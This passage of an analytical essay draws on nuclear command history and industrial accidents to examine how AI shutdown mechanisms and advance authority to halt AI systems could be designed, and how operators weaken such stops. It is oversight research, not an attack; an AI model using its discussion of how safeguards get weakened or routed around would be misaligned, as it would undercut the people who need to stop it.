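The American record comes from a rich country with many weapons and several ways to communicate with them. A state with few weapons and fragile communications has more reason to fear that its weapons will fail when needed.

Narang argues that every state must hand over the ability to fire at some point, because somebody in the field has to launch the weapon. He therefore finds it more useful to ask when a state does this than to sort states into assertive and delegative, as older work did. Pakistan, for example, relies on short-range nuclear missiles to deter an invasion by India's stronger conventional forces. In peacetime its leaders appear to keep tight control and store the components separately. If India mobilised, Narang expects them to assemble the missiles and send them towards the front, where crews could probably fire without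 further technical permission. Pakistan might then have ten "redlines" instead of one, because each brigadier with a missile battery would have to judge whether the country was about to fall.

He expects North Korea to loosen control early in a crisis too, since an American attack could quickly cut its leader off from the missile units. China seems to be at the other extreme. It has stored warheads separately from its land-based missiles and planned to keep central control even after suffering a nuclear strike, accepting some risk that its weapons would fail.

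Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, calls the early-crisis pattern "conditional control" and puts Russia in the same group. Russia has coded locks, but he expects it to remove them while mobilising. This is dangerous because the state gives up its safeguards when its officers are most frightened and least sure of what is happening.

Fear of an enemy only partly explains how tightly leaders control nuclear weapons. Arceneaux's dissertation, *Beyond the Rubicon* (2019), names three influences on control: a stronger conventional enemy, threats to the regime at home, and the independence of the armed forces. He tested the theory on India, Pakistan and South Africa, partly through interviews with officials. Leaders who distrust their own army have a reason to keep the weapons locked. Leaders loosen control when they fear losing the arsenal more than they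 fear its misuse.

Much of this is inference, because states hide their command systems. Narang presents several of his cases as hypotheses, and nobody has seen Pakistan or North Korea hand over control in a major war.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

It is a mistake to treat an AI kill switch as the equivalent of a permissive action link (PAL), the lock on a nuclear weapon. A PAL secures a weapon that does nothing until someone fires it, whereas a deployed AI system is already running and will keep running if nobody acts.

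In AI, the always/never tradeoff applies to shutting the system down. Failing to stop it when necessary breaks the "always" requirement, and stopping it unnecessarily breaks the "never" requirement. The equivalent of a permissive action link (PAL) is anything that makes the shutdown harder to use, such as a second signature or a confirming test.

Suppose a company lets either of two executives halt its system, and its staff can reach each one within an hour 90% of the time. The staff will reach at least one 99% of the time. Suppose also that each executive has a 5% chance of ordering a needless stop in a given year. If they make mistakes independently, the company can expect a false stop about one year in ten. If both must approve, false stops fall to about one year in 400, but the staff will reach both executives only 81% of the time, and even then one may refuse.

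The incentives also differ. Lemnitzer wanted fewer obstacles to firing a weapon because he would bear the consequences if a valid order failed. An AI company bears the loss from every unnecessary shutdown but may bear only a small share of the loss from failing to shut down when it should, so it has a reason to want more obstacles to stopping. But the behaviour is the same in both cases. People who bear the losses from a safeguard's errors tend to resist or weaken it, and they often have a respectable argument for doing so.

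Operators can weaken a safeguard without removing it. Before 1977, Minuteman crews had a panel for entering a code, but its switches were left at zeros, so it didn't stop them from unlocking their missiles on their own. A company could likewise have a kill switch that passes every technical test but require so many approvals that nobody could use it in time. An inspector would learn more from the company's checklists than from the switch, just as Blair's best evidence came from the crews' manuals.

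The comparison is weaker in other ways. A locked weapon still serves its main purpose of deterring an enemy, so the lock does little harm in peacetime. Commanders worried that locks might hamper them in a war that never came, whereas an AI operator starts losing money as soon as the system stops. AI operators may therefore be more reluctant to shut a system down than commanders were to accept locks.

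An unauthorised nuclear launch is also more severe than a false stop of an AI system. The launch could destroy a city and can't be undone, while a false stop usually costs money and the operator can restart the system. In the earlier alarm example, society gained from stopping even though about 105 of every 106 stops were false, but nobody would accept 105 mistaken launches for each justified one. An AI stop should usually lean much further towards "always" than a nuclear weapon does, except where people depend on the system so heavily that a halt could kill them.

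A PAL also has a simpler task than most controls on AI, because it only has to block one event. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired American general, writes that he expects it to be far harder to enforce prohibitions on AI agents in military systems than to direct them towards particular tasks. This is an argument for a general stop, because an operator can halt the whole agent without a complete list of forbidden actions.

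Some AI controls do resemble a nuclear lock. Nitzberg suggested chips that need permission signals to keep running, so a reluctant operator could not keep a system on by doing nothing. Lemnitzer's objection applies almost unchanged to these chips, because a broken communications link could shut down a system that people need.

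## Nuclear archives: authority given in advance and systems that default to stopping

A lock that needs a code from headquarters is useful only while someone can reach headquarters. The Eisenhower administration worried about losing that contact even before anyone had fitted the locks. It responded with pre-delegation, giving subordinates authority in advance to act under stated conditions without a further order. If an attack killed the President or cut off Washington, a few commanders could decide on their own to use nuclear weapons. In the same years, the Air Force developed the opposite rule for its bombers, requiring a crew that heard nothing to turn back.

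### What Eisenhower authorised

In April 1956 Eisenhower allowed the forces defending American airspace to use nuclear weapons against an air attack. James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, recounted this in 1958 in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, while checking a draft of the later instructions. In May 1957 Eisenhower extended the authority to attacks from the sea, attacks on American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. Officials took until late 1959 to turn these authorizations into orders that commanders could follow.

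According to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), the heads of Strategic Air Command and of the American forces in Europe and the Atlantic were among those who received the authority. They could fire at incoming bombers, or at submarines about to launch missiles, without consulting anyone. If the Soviet Union attacked American forces overseas, a commander first had to make every effort to reach the President that the survival of the command allowed. If that failed, the commander could use nuclear weapons against the attackers but not automatically strike Soviet territory. The National Security Archive explains that the head of Strategic Air Command could do that only if the United States itself was attacked and nobody could reach the President.

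The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could speak to the President or a successor. In the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the Joint Chiefs also told the commander to make sure nobody assumed this authority "through accident or misinformation".

Eisenhower gave the authority reluctantly. In June 1958 he objected that letting a local commander decide would be "getting pretty far out", and he kept tightening the wording into 1960. He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that nobody else had seen them. His Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, feared that allies would hear of the instructions and restrict or expel American forces. Eisenhower went ahead because an attack might cut communications. Burr adds that Eisenhower could tolerate the risks because he didn't expect the Soviets to start a war that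 would destroy them.

Lay's comments on the draft show how hard the conditions were to write. The draft defined an attack as a major assault that threatened the country or its main forces, but its examples included a single submarine trying to enter an American port underwater. It also let commanders assume that an unidentified attacker was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked whether an attacking aircraft or submarine might belong to a Middle Eastern country. Commanders could strike every part of an attacking force, including those inside Soviet territory, so he thought defence with long-range weapons might amount to retaliation.

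The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the head of Atlantic Command to try every means of communication, and to establish that communication was impossible, before he could assume that the United States had been attacked. Much of the order is still secret, so other conditions may have applied. But a loss of contact is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose a headquarters loses all contact by accident once every ten years, and the chance of an attack that cuts contact is one in a thousand each year. About 99% of the losses of contact would then be accidents.

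The system also relied on the commanders' restraint. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. Feaver and Geers quote the remark in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. Nothing in the declassified instructions allowed a commander to order such a strike.

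### What later presidents did with the instructions

Kennedy inherited the instructions in January 1961. McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate who faced a large Russian military action and couldn't reach him might start a nuclear war. Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

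His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, concluded that pre-delegation was "not in the US interest". In January 1963 he told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, so only the President should decide how to respond. In March 1964 he nevertheless recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version. Johnson approved it, understanding it to be basically the same as Eisenhower's. During that year's election campaign, Johnson publicly denied that commanders had any such authority. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

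The records don't fully show why McNamara renewed an arrangement he thought dangerous. A likely reason is that withdrawing it carried an obvious risk, because one strike on Washington could then have left the forces without orders, while keeping it risked a mistake that nobody had yet made.

In October 1968 Johnson's advisers finally recommended substantial changes to the instructions, by then codenamed Furtherance. Under the existing version, if the President died or disappeared during an attack, it would have led to a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country was responsible. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, reports that the new version allowed a limited response against the country responsible, and a non-nuclear response to a conventional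 attack. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, told Johnson that the old arrangement "was dangerous", and the Joint Chiefs agreed.

Feaver and Geers report that the United States planned to revoke at least some of the authority in 1976. The public doesn't know whether any of it survives. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, writes that only the President can decide to launch, but the secret instructions covered cases where nobody could reach the President.

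### Bombers that turned back unless told to go on

The Air Force developed its fail-safe procedure because it wanted to get bombers off the ground sooner. In the State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, the head of the Air Force complained of poor warning, slow decisions and a lack of authority to launch the bombers on alert. He proposed briefing crews before take-off to turn back at a set point on their route unless they received a "go" word. Commanders could then launch on a doubtful warning, because a launch would no longer commit the bombers to an attack.

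According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, the turning point varied with every mission. A crew that reached it without a coded order to proceed had to go home, and a crew that received the order still had to check it with base. The Air Force also called this positive control, although Feaver would call it negative control because its effect was to prevent an unauthorised attack.

Fail-safe had the same weakness that Lemnitzer saw in coded locks. If an enemy jammed the radio, a bomber with a valid mission would turn back. The Air Force accepted this weakness because the procedure came with permission to launch early, which it badly wanted. Operators may therefore be less hostile to a safe default if it lets them do something that would otherwise be too risky, but they will then do the risky thing more often.

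### Why the airborne alert lasted until 1968

Strategic Air Command aimed to keep a third of its aircraft loaded and ready to take off from the ground, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. A surprise attack might still have destroyed them on the ground, so the command also kept some bombers in the air. From September to December 1958, in a test called Head Start, nuclear-armed B-52s flew continuously from Maine over Canada and Greenland. The crews received regular radio messages that needed no answer. The National Security Archive says the crews stayed in their orbits unless they received a different message sending them towards Soviet territory.

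Later the command kept twelve armed B-52s in the air at all times. *SAC's Deadly Daily Dozen*, an article in Time, described them as the minimum force the United States could strike back with if the Soviets destroyed all 100 of the command's bases. Commanders would have lost that capability by ending the flights.

In January 1961 a B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. Flights of armed B-52s continued, and in January 1966 another collided with its refuelling aircraft near Palomares, Spain, and two of its four bombs scattered plutonium over the countryside. McNamara proposed ending the flights that year, but the Joint Chiefs and Strategic Air Command objected, and a compromise left four bombers in the air each day. The routine flights ended only after another armed B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 and contaminated the sea ice.

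Fail-safe did not help in any of these accidents, because it was designed to stop a bomber from attacking without orders, and these bombers crashed. A safe default protects against the failure its designers had in mind, but it can make an activity look safer than it is.

The Thule accident in 1968 added another crash and another diplomatic problem, but people had already known for seven years that an armed bomber could crash. The United States also had less to lose by ending the flights, because by then it had many more missiles in silos and submarines that could strike back if its air bases were destroyed. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, says that as arsenals grew, planners worried less about losing all their weapons and more about losing their leaders. The 1966 compromise was a partial stop, which suggests that the commanders' objections were already weakening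 before the Thule crash.

### When silence leads to a launch

The Soviet system known as Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", was meant for a war in which the country's leaders had been killed. Feaver and Geers say it provided for a nuclear response if it detected physical signs of a nuclear strike. Admiral James Winnefeld, a former vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs, calls it automated and says Russia reportedly uses it. How much it leaves to human officers is hard to establish from public sources.

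Fail-safe and Perimeter responded to the loss of command in opposite ways. A bomber crew that heard nothing went home, so the worst result of a broken radio was a failure to retaliate. Perimeter made retaliation possible when no order could come, which removed an enemy's reason to kill the Soviet leaders first. But an accident that looked enough like an attack could lead to a launch with no leader available to stop it. McNamara had worried that a human commander would also mistake an accident for an attack.

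Britain has used a much simpler arrangement. The prime minister writes a letter telling a submarine's commander what to do in a nuclear war, and the letter stays locked in a safe on board. The commander therefore doesn't have to interpret silence as an order to fire or not to fire.

Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, proposed combining a delay with a default to launch. A president who was unsure whether an attack was real could order a response that would begin a few hours later. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the response would go ahead if the attack was real and the president had died. Winnefeld argues that this is safer than making an irreversible choice within minutes.

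He accepts that the plan could fail if a false warning led to an order and the President or the whole command system was then lost, but he thinks the odds of this are minuscule. The odds would be minuscule if the failures were independent, but he also says that a cyber attack could produce a false warning, and an intruder who could do that might also be able to block the cancellation.

### Destroying a missile after launch

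A missile, unlike a bomber, can't turn back. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a way to stop a missile launched by accident or without authority. Satellites and sensors near the silos would detect the launch, and a control centre would decide whether anyone had authorised it. If nobody had, the centre would send a coded signal by satellite and the missile would destroy itself in space. Frankel rejected disarming the warhead instead, although that would have been cheaper, because the target country might retaliate unless it saw the missile destroyed.

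The technology was ordinary. Safety officers could already destroy test missiles that went off course, and Frankel calculated that the satellite would need no more than 12 watts to transmit the signal. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1971 that a country whose weapon was involved in an accident would make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. Frankel searched archives and asked former officials, but found no official American study of how to disable or destroy a missile in flight.

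The military objected that an enemy might get hold of the signal. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) reports that General Thomas Power, an early head of Strategic Air Command, argued that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let people who knew its secrets turn the missiles into duds. This objection is serious because a stolen set of codes could disarm much of the force during a war, whereas an accidental launch might involve one missile.

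Frankel replied that each missile could carry a random number as its code. A 32-digit binary number has about four billion possible values, so an enemy allowed 100 guesses would have about one chance in 43 million. Theft was a bigger problem, so he suggested keeping the codes at several sites or splitting each one between them. Suppose the government splits a code among five centres and any three can reconstruct it. If each centre independently has a 5% chance of harbouring a spy, an enemy has about one chance in 860 of getting the whole code, compared with one in 20 if a single centre holds it. If each centre is reachable 90% of the time, at least three will be reachable 99% of the time.

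Frankel's last safeguard was a separate code that would permanently switch off a missile's self-destruct system. Leaders would send it once they had irrevocably decided to fight, making stolen destruct codes useless. But the leaders could then no longer change their minds, and if the code didn't get through in a war, the missile would remain vulnerable to stolen destruct codes.

Frankel had a good answer to guessing and a reasonable one to theft, but he could not give commanders the guarantee they wanted. Bundy told him that a president would want to hear that there was "no risk". Frankel also considered whether leaders who could destroy their own missiles in flight might launch them more readily. He acknowledged that a president might "play chicken" with them, but thought the history of the previous forty years made this unlikely. The Air Force's reason for wanting fail-safe suggests that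 the concern was more realistic than he thought.

Retired submarine commanders were uneasy about Frankel's idea, mainly because it might make the weapons less reliable. But if forced to choose, they showed some preference for it over coded locks. Frankel thought overruling a launch afterwards was less of an affront to a commander than preventing it. Operators may care about who controls the start of an action as well as whether someone can stop it.

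Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, a technology executive, revived the proposal in 2024. They argued that modern encryption made a secure abort signal possible and that the Pentagon should include one in Sentinel, the planned replacement for Minuteman. As of May 2026, the United States could not recall or destroy its land-based or submarine-launched nuclear missiles in flight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It could still recall bombers, but not weapons they had already released.

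### From authority to fire to authority to halt

Nuclear pre-delegation mostly removed obstacles to acting. Advance authority to stop an AI system, which some people have proposed, would remove obstacles to halting.

Feaver and Geers make a similar distinction in computer security, between defending a network and striking back. Attacks on networks are fast, surprising and technical, which is a reason to let specialists respond without waiting for political leaders. But it is often hard to tell who the attacker is, and most attacks do limited damage, so there is less reason to let those specialists strike back. Blocking malicious traffic doesn't require knowing who sent it. After someone infected American military networks in 2008, the Pentagon banned flash drives worldwide without establishing for certain who was responsible. Feaver and Geers conclude that advance authority for cyber commanders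 will probably be for defence. Shutting down a foreign computer is riskier, because it may also be running something that people's health depends on.

Much like a network's defenders, an operator can halt its own AI system before it knows whether a hacker, a bug or the model itself caused the problem. The case for giving authority in advance is therefore stronger for halting an AI system than it was for nuclear weapons, unless many people depend on the system.

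However, pre-delegation was a solution for leaders who couldn't be reached. An AI company's leaders may be reachable but unwilling to stop, and the delegate may be unwilling too. Eisenhower had to restrain generals who might be too eager to act, but an employee authorized to halt a profitable product may be too hesitant.

This also changes the effect of unclear conditions. An eager commander could have read Lay's single submarine as an attack, while a reluctant engineer could read "serious loss of control" so narrowly that no incident would meet it. A measurable condition, such as an agent creating login credentials that nobody approved, would be harder to evade.

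Mistaken triggers remain a problem, because a monitoring fault can look like a fault in the AI system, just as a broken telephone line can look like an attack on Washington. If an AI system shuts down automatically when contact is lost, most shutdowns may be accidental. That may be acceptable only for a system such as a research model that staff can restart in an hour.

An enemy could also capture the authority. Feaver and Geers point out that a commander with advance authority must hold everything needed to give a valid order, and so can make an unauthorised order look genuine. Likewise, anyone who takes over the engineer's account could shut down every customer's service. Splitting the authority would make this harder, as it would for Frankel's codes, but it would also let a reluctant colleague block the stop.

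Two of Eisenhower's precautions would weaken an engineer's authority to halt an AI system. His commanders had to try to consult the President, and their authority ended once they could. Under the same rules, the decision to halt would return to the chief executive, the person with the most to lose from stopping, whenever the executive could be reached.

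## Accident investigations: stops that were available and not used

No American commander ever had to act on Eisenhower's instructions, so the archives show only what officials planned and feared. Accident investigators study decisions that people made about running systems. In several well-known accidents, someone who had the means and authority to stop the system kept it going. Investigators often blamed money, but they also found divided authority, misplaced confidence and bad information, and separating these causes takes some care.

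### Piper Alpha: a fire fed from other platforms

Piper Alpha was a North Sea oil and gas platform operated by the American company Occidental. A disaster there killed 167 men on the night of 6 July 1988. According to a parliamentary debate in Hansard (1990), Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, believed that staff had restarted a pump without knowing that someone had removed a safety valve, and that the escaping gas exploded.

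Pipelines connected Piper to other platforms, including Texaco's Tartan and Claymore, which, like Piper, belonged to Occidental. The first explosion came at about 22:00. Loss Prevention Bulletin reports that the high-pressure gas line to Tartan burst at about 22:20, a line operated by Total at about 22:50, and the gas line to Claymore at about 23:20. The Tartan line at first released about three tonnes of gas a second.

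Each platform's managers controlled its own production and shutdown, as BTW Media explains, so the manager on Piper could not directly stop production on the linked platforms when Piper caught fire. That decision fell to the managers of those platforms, who could see the fire but whose own platforms were not burning.

Claymore and Tartan kept producing while Piper burned, but their managers' motive is less certain. The usual account is that they feared the cost of a shutdown or were waiting for permission from shore, but managers who expected Piper's crew to put the fire out would have behaved in the same way. The owners' incentives also differed. Texaco would have paid for a shutdown on Tartan and had no platform of its own at risk in the fire, so it fits the model of an operator that bears little of the loss from failing to stop. Occidental owned both Claymore and Piper, so it had a strong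 financial reason to give up some of Claymore's production to save Piper.

It is also unclear how many lives an earlier shutdown would have saved. Continued production could feed the fire, but the pipelines already held large amounts of oil and gas that would have remained after production stopped. The Tartan line burst only twenty minutes after the first explosion. In the earlier formula, the chance that a stop would prevent the harm was below one from the start and fell with each minute of delay.

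Occidental had also weakened an automatic safeguard on Piper itself. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reports Cullen's criticism that the company kept the diesel fire pumps in manual mode while divers were working, so the pumps wouldn't start automatically. Such a rule normally exists to keep divers from being sucked into the pumps' intakes. That danger was real, but Occidental accepted a larger one to avoid it. No other platform followed this practice, and Occidental continued it even after someone recommended a change.

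The British government also had a conflict of interest, because its energy department was responsible for both oil production and safety. Cullen recommended giving safety to a separate agency, the Health and Safety Executive. Energy Voice considers this recommendation perhaps the most important of his 106.

### Davis-Besse: the order nobody issued

The record is much fuller for the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, drafted an order to shut the station down, then agreed to a later shutdown date. The commission's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, interviewed the people involved and published his findings as *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002).

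A reactor of this type sits in a steel vessel with a lid about six inches thick. Control rods enter through tubes in the lid, called nozzles. If a crack runs all the way around a nozzle, the pressure inside the vessel can blow the nozzle out. Cooling water would then escape, and the fuel could melt. In early 2001, staff at another plant found cracks of this kind. That August the NRC asked the operators of the 12 most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, which they could do only with the reactors shut down.

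By November, ten of the 12 reactors had either had their nozzles inspected or were due to shut down in time. The NRC gave the eleventh an extra 19 days. FirstEnergy, which ran the twelfth, Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March.

The NRC's staff had good reason to think that Davis-Besse's nozzles were cracked. Operators had inspected the other six reactors of the same make and found cracks in all of them. FirstEnergy itself estimated that one to nine nozzles were leaking. The plant's licence allowed no leak from this part of the reactor and required a complete shutdown within 30 hours of finding one.

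In mid-November, the head of the NRC's reactor office sent his superiors a draft order to shut the plant down by the end of the year. He wrote that running it any longer without an inspection was "unacceptable". The commission's lawyers had no objection, and the order reached the commissioners on 21 November.

FirstEnergy had told the NRC that an early shutdown would mean closing the plant twice within a few months, and that fresh fuel wouldn't arrive until mid-February. It also warned of strain on the winter electricity supply and extra radiation exposure for the inspectors. One NRC engineer thought there were only two sets of the inspection equipment in the country, so the plant might have had to sit idle for six weeks waiting for one.

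Deregulation had made these costs more important to the company, although a reactor accident was no less harmful than before. Electricity producers could once pass most of the cost of a forced shutdown on to their customers, but by 2001 shareholders paid more of it. During the same period, the NRC adopted the goal of reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden" on the companies it supervised.

Around 27 November, an NRC manager phoned FirstEnergy's president, told him about the order, and asked what the company could offer instead. By that afternoon, FirstEnergy had offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then, train its staff further and put an extra operator in the control room.

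The next day, between 12 and 16 members of the NRC's staff met and voted twice. In the first vote, three of them chose issuing the order over accepting the offer. The official in charge then asked whether they thought a nozzle would blow out, or something else serious would happen, before 16 February. Everyone agreed this was unlikely.

The second vote was on a much easier question, whether an accident was unlikely. Everyone agreed that it was, but this didn't settle whether to accept the offer, because the threshold for stopping a reactor that might melt down is far below 50%. The three dissenters told the head of the office that they didn't feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and he dropped the order. The staff later told the commissioners' assistants that the plan did not explicitly meet four of the agency's five safety principles.

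The Inspector General also attributed the retreat to many of the staff being unwilling to act without absolute proof of a violation, although the law required only a lack of "reasonable assurance" that the plant was safe. Nobody could prove that a nozzle was leaking without inspecting it, and an inspection required stopping the reactor, so these staff wanted proof that they could get only after a shutdown.

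The deadline was also a weakness. The staff had chosen 31 December for practical reasons, and they had no good answer when the commissioners' assistants asked why the plant would be less safe on 5 January. Cracks grow gradually, so no single day makes the difference, and any other date would have faced the same objection. The late test in the earlier example had a similar problem, since waiting one more hour always seemed worthwhile.

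One official said that the NRC was reluctant to act in "gray" cases because companies might challenge its orders in court. That fear was needless in this case, because FirstEnergy's president had already told the agency that he would close the plant voluntarily before the deadline if its experts remained unconvinced, and that a phone call would be enough.

On 16 February 2002 FirstEnergy shut the reactor down and found cracks in five of its 69 nozzles, none of which was about to blow out. But during the repairs, workers found a hole in the lid beside one nozzle, about five inches long and six inches deep. Acid from the cooling water had eaten through the structural steel, and only a stainless steel lining three-eighths of an inch thick was holding back the water. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, calls the damage the most serious safety issue at an American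 commercial reactor since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

The Inspector General concluded that a desire to reduce FirstEnergy's losses "in large part" drove the delay. The commissioners unanimously rejected this conclusion. Their chairman, Richard Meserve, replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003) that the staff considered cost only after concluding that the plant was safe enough. He pointed out that the cracks were within the range the staff had predicted, and said that the draft order was only a precaution in case FirstEnergy couldn't justify a later date.

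Both sides may be partly right. The staff probably believed the plant could run safely for six more weeks. But nobody suggested waiting was safer than stopping, so something other than safety must explain why they looked for a way to wait. One manager wrote in an email that it would be "clearly punitive" to shut a plant down while it waited for equipment. Missing records also weaken the commissioners' case. Nobody kept minutes of the meeting or a list of who attended, and the NRC wrote down its reasons only a year later, when everyone knew about the hole.

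### The 737 MAX: an estimate of fifteen more crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed soon after take-off. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On this flight the sensor was wrong, so MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed.

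The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, could have grounded the aircraft. Instead it issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond, while Boeing worked on new software. In early December, FAA engineers estimated that even with the directive in force, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life without a repair, killing over 2,900 people. The estimate appears in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic majority published in 2020.

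The committee describes this as a prediction of one crash every two years, a rate estimated for a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Only a few hundred were flying at the time, and the FAA expected Boeing to finish the repair by July 2019. If the risk is proportional to fleet size and flying time, about 350 aircraft flying for seven months would have had roughly a 2% chance of another crash. An official who expected the repair by then may have found that risk tolerable.

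That figure depended on the assumption that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly when MCAS misfired. If ten crews in 100 failed instead of one, the chance of a crash before July would rise to about 20%. Boeing had evidence that the assumption was too optimistic. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, compared with the four seconds expected under FAA guidance, and called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about this result.

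The FAA's method also made a guess look like a measurement. It turns subjective judgments into very precise numbers, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. In a later case about the MAX's engines, the FAA's own accident investigators complained that its risk assessments "relied too heavily on human judgement", according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*.

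In November 2018 a Boeing official told the union for American Airlines pilots that the repair would take "maybe six weeks-ish", but fifteen weeks later the aircraft still didn't have it. In the meantime Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more of them, bringing the fleet to 387.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off. Some FAA engineers in Seattle saw similarities with the first crash and recommended grounding the aircraft during the investigation, but top officials overruled them, according to a review by the Transportation Department's inspector general reported in Associated Press' *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023). One engineer's preliminary estimate put the risk of another crash at more than 13 times what the FAA's guidelines allow. An FAA official quoted in the same story said the analysis suggested a 25% chance of an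 accident within 60 days. On December's figures, the chance over 60 days would have been under 1%.

By 12 March, regulators in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX. That evening the head of the FAA said that its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next morning Boeing showed FAA officials an overlay of the two flights' paths, which were alike. Searchers in Ethiopia had also found a part showing that the wing flaps were retracted, as they must be for MCAS to operate. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, said he told his superior that they had to ground the fleet. The FAA issued the order at 3 p.m.

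FAA officials had some reason to hesitate. The inspector general found that they were also receiving information that the crash might not involve MCAS (quoted in AVweb). Foreign regulators had no better evidence, but they grounded the aircraft because the two crashes looked similar, while the FAA wanted to know the cause first. The inspector general found that waiting for detailed data was the agency's normal practice but called its processes "outdated" (CNN, 2023).

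The House committee has strong evidence that money influenced the aircraft's design. For example, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots couldn't switch freely between the MAX and the older 737, which gave Boeing a reason to avoid changes that would need extra training. The evidence that money kept the MAX flying after the first crash is much weaker. Bahrami had once worked for the industry's trade association, but the explanation he gave the committee was that aircraft designers count on pilots to handle failures. In February 2019 he described the first crash as a "one-off". He may simply have been wrong about how well pilots would cope.

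### Missile batteries, a test car and a leaking pipe

Stopping an automated system can put lives at risk. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing both crews. The batteries were there mainly to intercept ballistic missiles, which gave operators very little time to decide, so the system was mostly automated. Operators and commanders could have taken more control, but a slower response to a real missile might have let it kill the troops they were protecting.

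The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It also found faults in the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft and in the information the batteries received from other units. It recommended, among other things, giving the crews more control. The automatic mode was suited to a heavy missile attack, but there were far more friendly aircraft in the sky than enemy missiles.

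In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her several seconds before the impact, but Uber had already limited the car's automatic braking. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, Uber had programmed the system to briefly delay hard braking after it detected an emergency, because false alarms could make the car brake needlessly. Uber had also turned off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

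Uber relied on the person behind the wheel to brake, and she was looking at her phone. The board named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Needless braking is dangerous, since another car may hit the test car from behind, but Uber removed an automatic stop without making sure that the human who replaced it was watching the road.

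In August 2012, staff at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a leak in a pipe. Chevron's policy allowed any of them to stop work they thought was unsafe. But the unit kept running while workers and firefighters looked for the source of the leak, and the corroded pipe ruptured. A cloud of flammable vapour surrounded the workers and caught fire. They all survived, but thousands of people living nearby sought medical treatment.

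The U.S. Chemical Safety Board criticised Chevron for leaving the unit running and doubted that a general right to stop work was enough. To use that right, a worker must be confident enough to halt a large unit while senior colleagues keep working beside it. California later wrote rules on who may shut down a refinery unit.

### How much of the reluctance came from cost

Every one of these stops would have cost something, but it doesn't follow that cost was the reason nobody used them.

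| Case | Who could have stopped it | What stopping would have cost | Other reasons it continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha | Managers of Claymore and Tartan, each for their own platform | Lost production | Divided authority |
| Davis-Besse | The NRC or FirstEnergy | An extra shutdown and idle weeks | Demand for proof, an arbitrary deadline |
| 737 MAX | The FAA, Boeing or the airlines | A grounded fleet | Faith in pilots, missing test results |
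| Patriot | Crews and their commanders | Perhaps a missed missile | Trust in software, poor identification |
| Uber | Uber's engineers or the driver | Needless braking | A distracted driver, weak supervision |
| Chevron Richmond | Staff and managers | Lost production | Reliance on a general right to stop work |

The evidence that cost was a motive for not stopping is strongest at Davis-Besse, where officials discussed it in emails and interviews, and at Uber, whose engineers suppressed the braking to avoid false stops. The evidence is also good for the Patriot batteries, if "cost" includes the lives a missed missile might have taken. In the other three cases, the motive is mostly inferred from what the operator or the regulator stood to lose.

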